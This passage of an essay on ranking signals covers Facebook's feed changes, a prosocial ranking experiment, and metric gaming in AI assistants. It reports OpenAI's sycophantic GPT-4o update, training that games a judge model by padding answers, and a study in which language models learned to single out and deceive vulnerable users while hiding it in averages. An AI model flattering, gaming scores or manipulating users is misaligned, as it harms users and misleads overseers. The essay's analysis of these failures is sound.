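
In spring 2020 Facebook also reduced the boost it gave to political and health posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Staff then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier to improve wellbeing, but now a proposal for a healthier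 feed could be rejected for lowering it.

### Demoting posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook also tried adding a signal not based on clicks. It asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely to be rated bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that engineers then trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. This reduced the amount of objectionable content users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often.

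The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. In practice, Facebook would weaken the new signal to keep visits from falling. A Facebook spokesman said the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But the summary of the first test gave the drop in visits as the reason for trying another approach.

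Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out different wordings until it finds an innocuous survey question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the question was partly a way for the company to act on those existing measures under a name that was easier to defend.

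### Short-term losses and later gains

A drop in visits during a short test may not last. Cunningham and colleagues collected cases in which a platform changed how much weight it gave to the quality of posts, and the early result differed from the later one.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube counted watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
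| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed quality terms for some users | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |

These cases suggest that Facebook might have regained the visits it lost with the first "bad for the world" model if it had waited, though nobody can know. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix it is hard to persuade people that something that hurts their numbers now will be good in two years.

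Most platforms at the workshop gave quality substantial weight, and participants generally believed that many kinds of quality signal raise retention, which is still a form of engagement. The cases show that adding quality signals can be good for business, which makes companies more likely to keep them, but they don't show whether users are better off.

Some tests measured content directly. When Facebook also used predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. When it used taps on the small X that dismisses a post, the share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

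Removing the ranking formula altogether is a poor alternative. In 2020 researchers gave some users a feed sorted mainly by date. Over three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20%, respectively. The usual ranking had included quality signals as well as engagement, and sorting by date discarded both. In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds substantially cut political news, untrustworthy content, clicks and reactions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Although this changed what people saw, it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

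### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of alternative signals ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, asked researchers to propose new ranking algorithms and chose five, three through a competition. A browser extension rearranged the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers in the United States without the platforms' cooperation. Each of the 9,386 people in the final sample saw either the platforms' usual ranking or one of the five alternatives.

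Two of the algorithms promoted posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third showed political posts that went against party stereotypes, a fourth showed political posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and a fifth added news from reliable sources.

The table gives the average effect of the five algorithms compared with the usual ranking.

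| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of recent experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Wellbeing | No detectable effect |

A company that added these signals to reduce political hostility would have made people's experience of the feed slightly worse. Most of that loss came from the algorithm that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and surprising views can be unpleasant to read, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The trade-off depended on the design, since the algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard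 deviations without significantly worsening people's experience.

On X, four of the five alternatives appeared to increase time spent, so there was room to improve both engagement and benefit to users. This matters because people often assume that a platform has already found the ranking that keeps users longest, in which case any signal added for their benefit must reduce engagement.

The result on hostility is less secure than it looks because the researchers examined ten main outcomes. If those were independent, chance alone would put at least one below the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. In the result's favour, the estimates for all five algorithms are in the same direction, and two earlier experiments found effects of similar size. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones, so the same changes might have larger effects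 if a platform made them.

### Why OpenAI's tests passed a sycophantic model

The same problem occurred in an assistant with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update added a reward for thumbs-up ratings and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and how recent its training data was. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments separately, and each had looked beneficial. If three changes each add 4 points of flattery, and users are harmed only above 10, each change passes on its own, but the three together reach 12 and harm users.

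OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so a good result on those ratings was weak evidence that the model had improved. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Some did say that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

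Before restoring the old version, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try new versions early, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in future.

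Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch flattery that people tire of, but not flattery they continue to enjoy. An assistant that never flatters people could pass a sycophancy test, but they might still come to rely on it because it is patient and always available. In May 2025 OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of its pre-release checks.

### How a combined score can be exploited

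Adding a signal closes off some ways of raising a score and leaves others open. Suppose a developer scores an assistant on user ratings and a judge model's verdict on how useful its answers are, weighted equally. Training could change the assistant in three ways, all equally easy to learn. After an episode of flattery, the developer adds a sycophancy check with the same weight.

| Change | Ratings | Judge | Sycophancy check | Total before | Total after |
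|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flattery | +6 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| More padding | +1 | +4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More accuracy | +2 | +2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With the check added, training favours padding instead of flattery, because the judge scores long answers as useful even when they aren't. Training still doesn't favour accuracy, so the problem has moved, but users may be better off because padding wastes their time, whereas flattery can distort their judgement. If the developer then adds a penalty of 2 for padding, training favours accuracy.

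More generally, if a unit of effort spent on a change raises signal i by eᵢ, and that signal has weight wᵢ, effort goes first to the change with the largest sum of wᵢeᵢ. A new signal helps if it falls when someone exploits the old ones and has enough weight to alter which change scores highest. With a weight of 0.2, the sycophancy check would have taken only 0.8 points off flattery's score, leaving it highest at 5.2. Goodhart's law therefore applies to the combined score as well as to each signal.

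Several signals protect a system better when they fail for different reasons. If an exploit has a 20% chance of getting past each of three signals, and the chances are independent, it gets past all three less than 1% of the time. If the signals share a weakness, that figure could be as high as 20%. The three measures in OpenAI's A/B test shared a weakness because all depended on how users responded to the model during the trial.

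Even independent signals give limited protection when a company adds them up, because a large enough rise in one can offset falls in the others. Facebook's billion-point posts are an extreme example. Capping each signal or training under constraints prevents this, but both still depend on the signals being right.

### Changing the people who give the ratings

An assistant or a feed can also raise its score by changing what its users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how ordinary training can reward this. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one is worth −100 by his present preferences. But it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0. If the system counts each item by how Bob feels at the time, showing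 him conspiracy theories for n steps earns

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

This is positive when n is greater than 2, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead should convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come close to this objective.

Extra signals may not help, because the same person supplies them. Once Bob believes the videos, he clicks on them, gives them a thumbs-up and tells a survey that the feed is worth his time. All three signals are then positive, and each would meet a required minimum. A measure that doesn't depend on Bob's opinion, such as how much he sleeps or how often he sees friends, is harder to corrupt in this way.

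Judging everything by a person's original preferences can also go wrong, because a therapy chatbot that did so might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that its client would otherwise have come to question. Planning over a shorter period can remove the reason to convert Bob, but it can create other incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

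One of the cautious objectives accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. It argues that systems people use every day will influence them anyway, and that developers should aim to govern that influence responsibly.

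Bob is an invented case, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports related behaviour in an experiment. Language models were trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiment shows that training can produce this strategy, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how many real people would fall for it.

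This kind of targeting would be very hard to see in averages. If an assistant lowered the wellbeing of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 157,000 answers in each group.

### Held-out measures, reweighting and control groups

A held-out measure is a signal that a company tracks but never uses to train a system or choose between versions. It can reveal when a gain is only a result of how the version was chosen. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions whose scores differ only by chance. The top scorer will typically be almost 1.9 standard deviations above average on the measure used to choose it, but will on average show no gain on an independent held-out measure.

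Facebook's 2018 surveys of feed quality served roughly as a held-back measure. They gave an early sign of trouble while MSI was doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's expert testers gave a similar warning. Both episodes suggest that a separate measure can catch what the main score misses, though neither compares a company that holds a measure back with one that doesn't. They also show that a warning helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' warning, and Facebook kept a positive weight on the anger reaction for more than a year after its data scientists linked that reaction to misinformation.

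A held-out measure stops being independent once a company uses it to decide which changes to release, because if a team tries enough changes, a worthless one will pass by chance. OpenAI's sycophancy tests can now block a release, which is a good use for them, but the company then needs another measure to check whether the tests still work.

Periodic reweighting means revising the formula as people and models learn to exploit it. *Aligning AI to Human Values* recommends it because any measure that becomes a target invites gaming, and because users' needs change. The best evidence for it is Facebook's reweighting of the angry reaction, which seems to have improved the feed without reducing activity. But the process can be slow, and Facebook took three years to cut the reaction's weight to zero. If creators find a loophole three months after each yearly revision, they can exploit it for nine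 months before the next one.

Reweighting also needs a target. Platforms often choose long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the best weights are hard to estimate even for this target. Experiments large and long enough to estimate them can test only a few combinations, and comparisons between existing users mix the effect of the weights with differences between people.

Keeping a control group on the old version addresses the timing problem. Platforms typically run launch tests for one or two weeks, but some also judge teams by comparing users who have the new features with a group that has gone six to twelve months without them. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos would have looked like a mistake after three weeks but a success after three months, and Facebook needed two years to see the benefit of its quality terms. For slow effects on activity, this is the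 best-supported of the three remedies.

Like other A/B tests, though, it misses much of any effect that reaches both groups, such as a change in what people post. Suppose half of the political posts people see are negative, and a new formula leads parties to write more negative posts. Users with the new formula then see 85% negative posts. The control group keeps the old formula but sees posts from the same parties, so its share rises to 80%. The test measures a rise of 5 points when the real rise is 35. A company could get a better estimate by changing the formula in some countries before others, although countries differ in other ways.

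This may explain why Facebook's own results seem to conflict. In a 2018 comparison with a control group, the MSI ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. That same year, many users said in repeated surveys that their feeds had got worse. If publishers had changed what they wrote for everyone, the new ranking could have sorted posts slightly better than the old one even as the posts themselves got worse. Because both groups would have seen the worse posts, comparing them would show only the improvement in sorting. Detecting the decline would require a measure followed over time.
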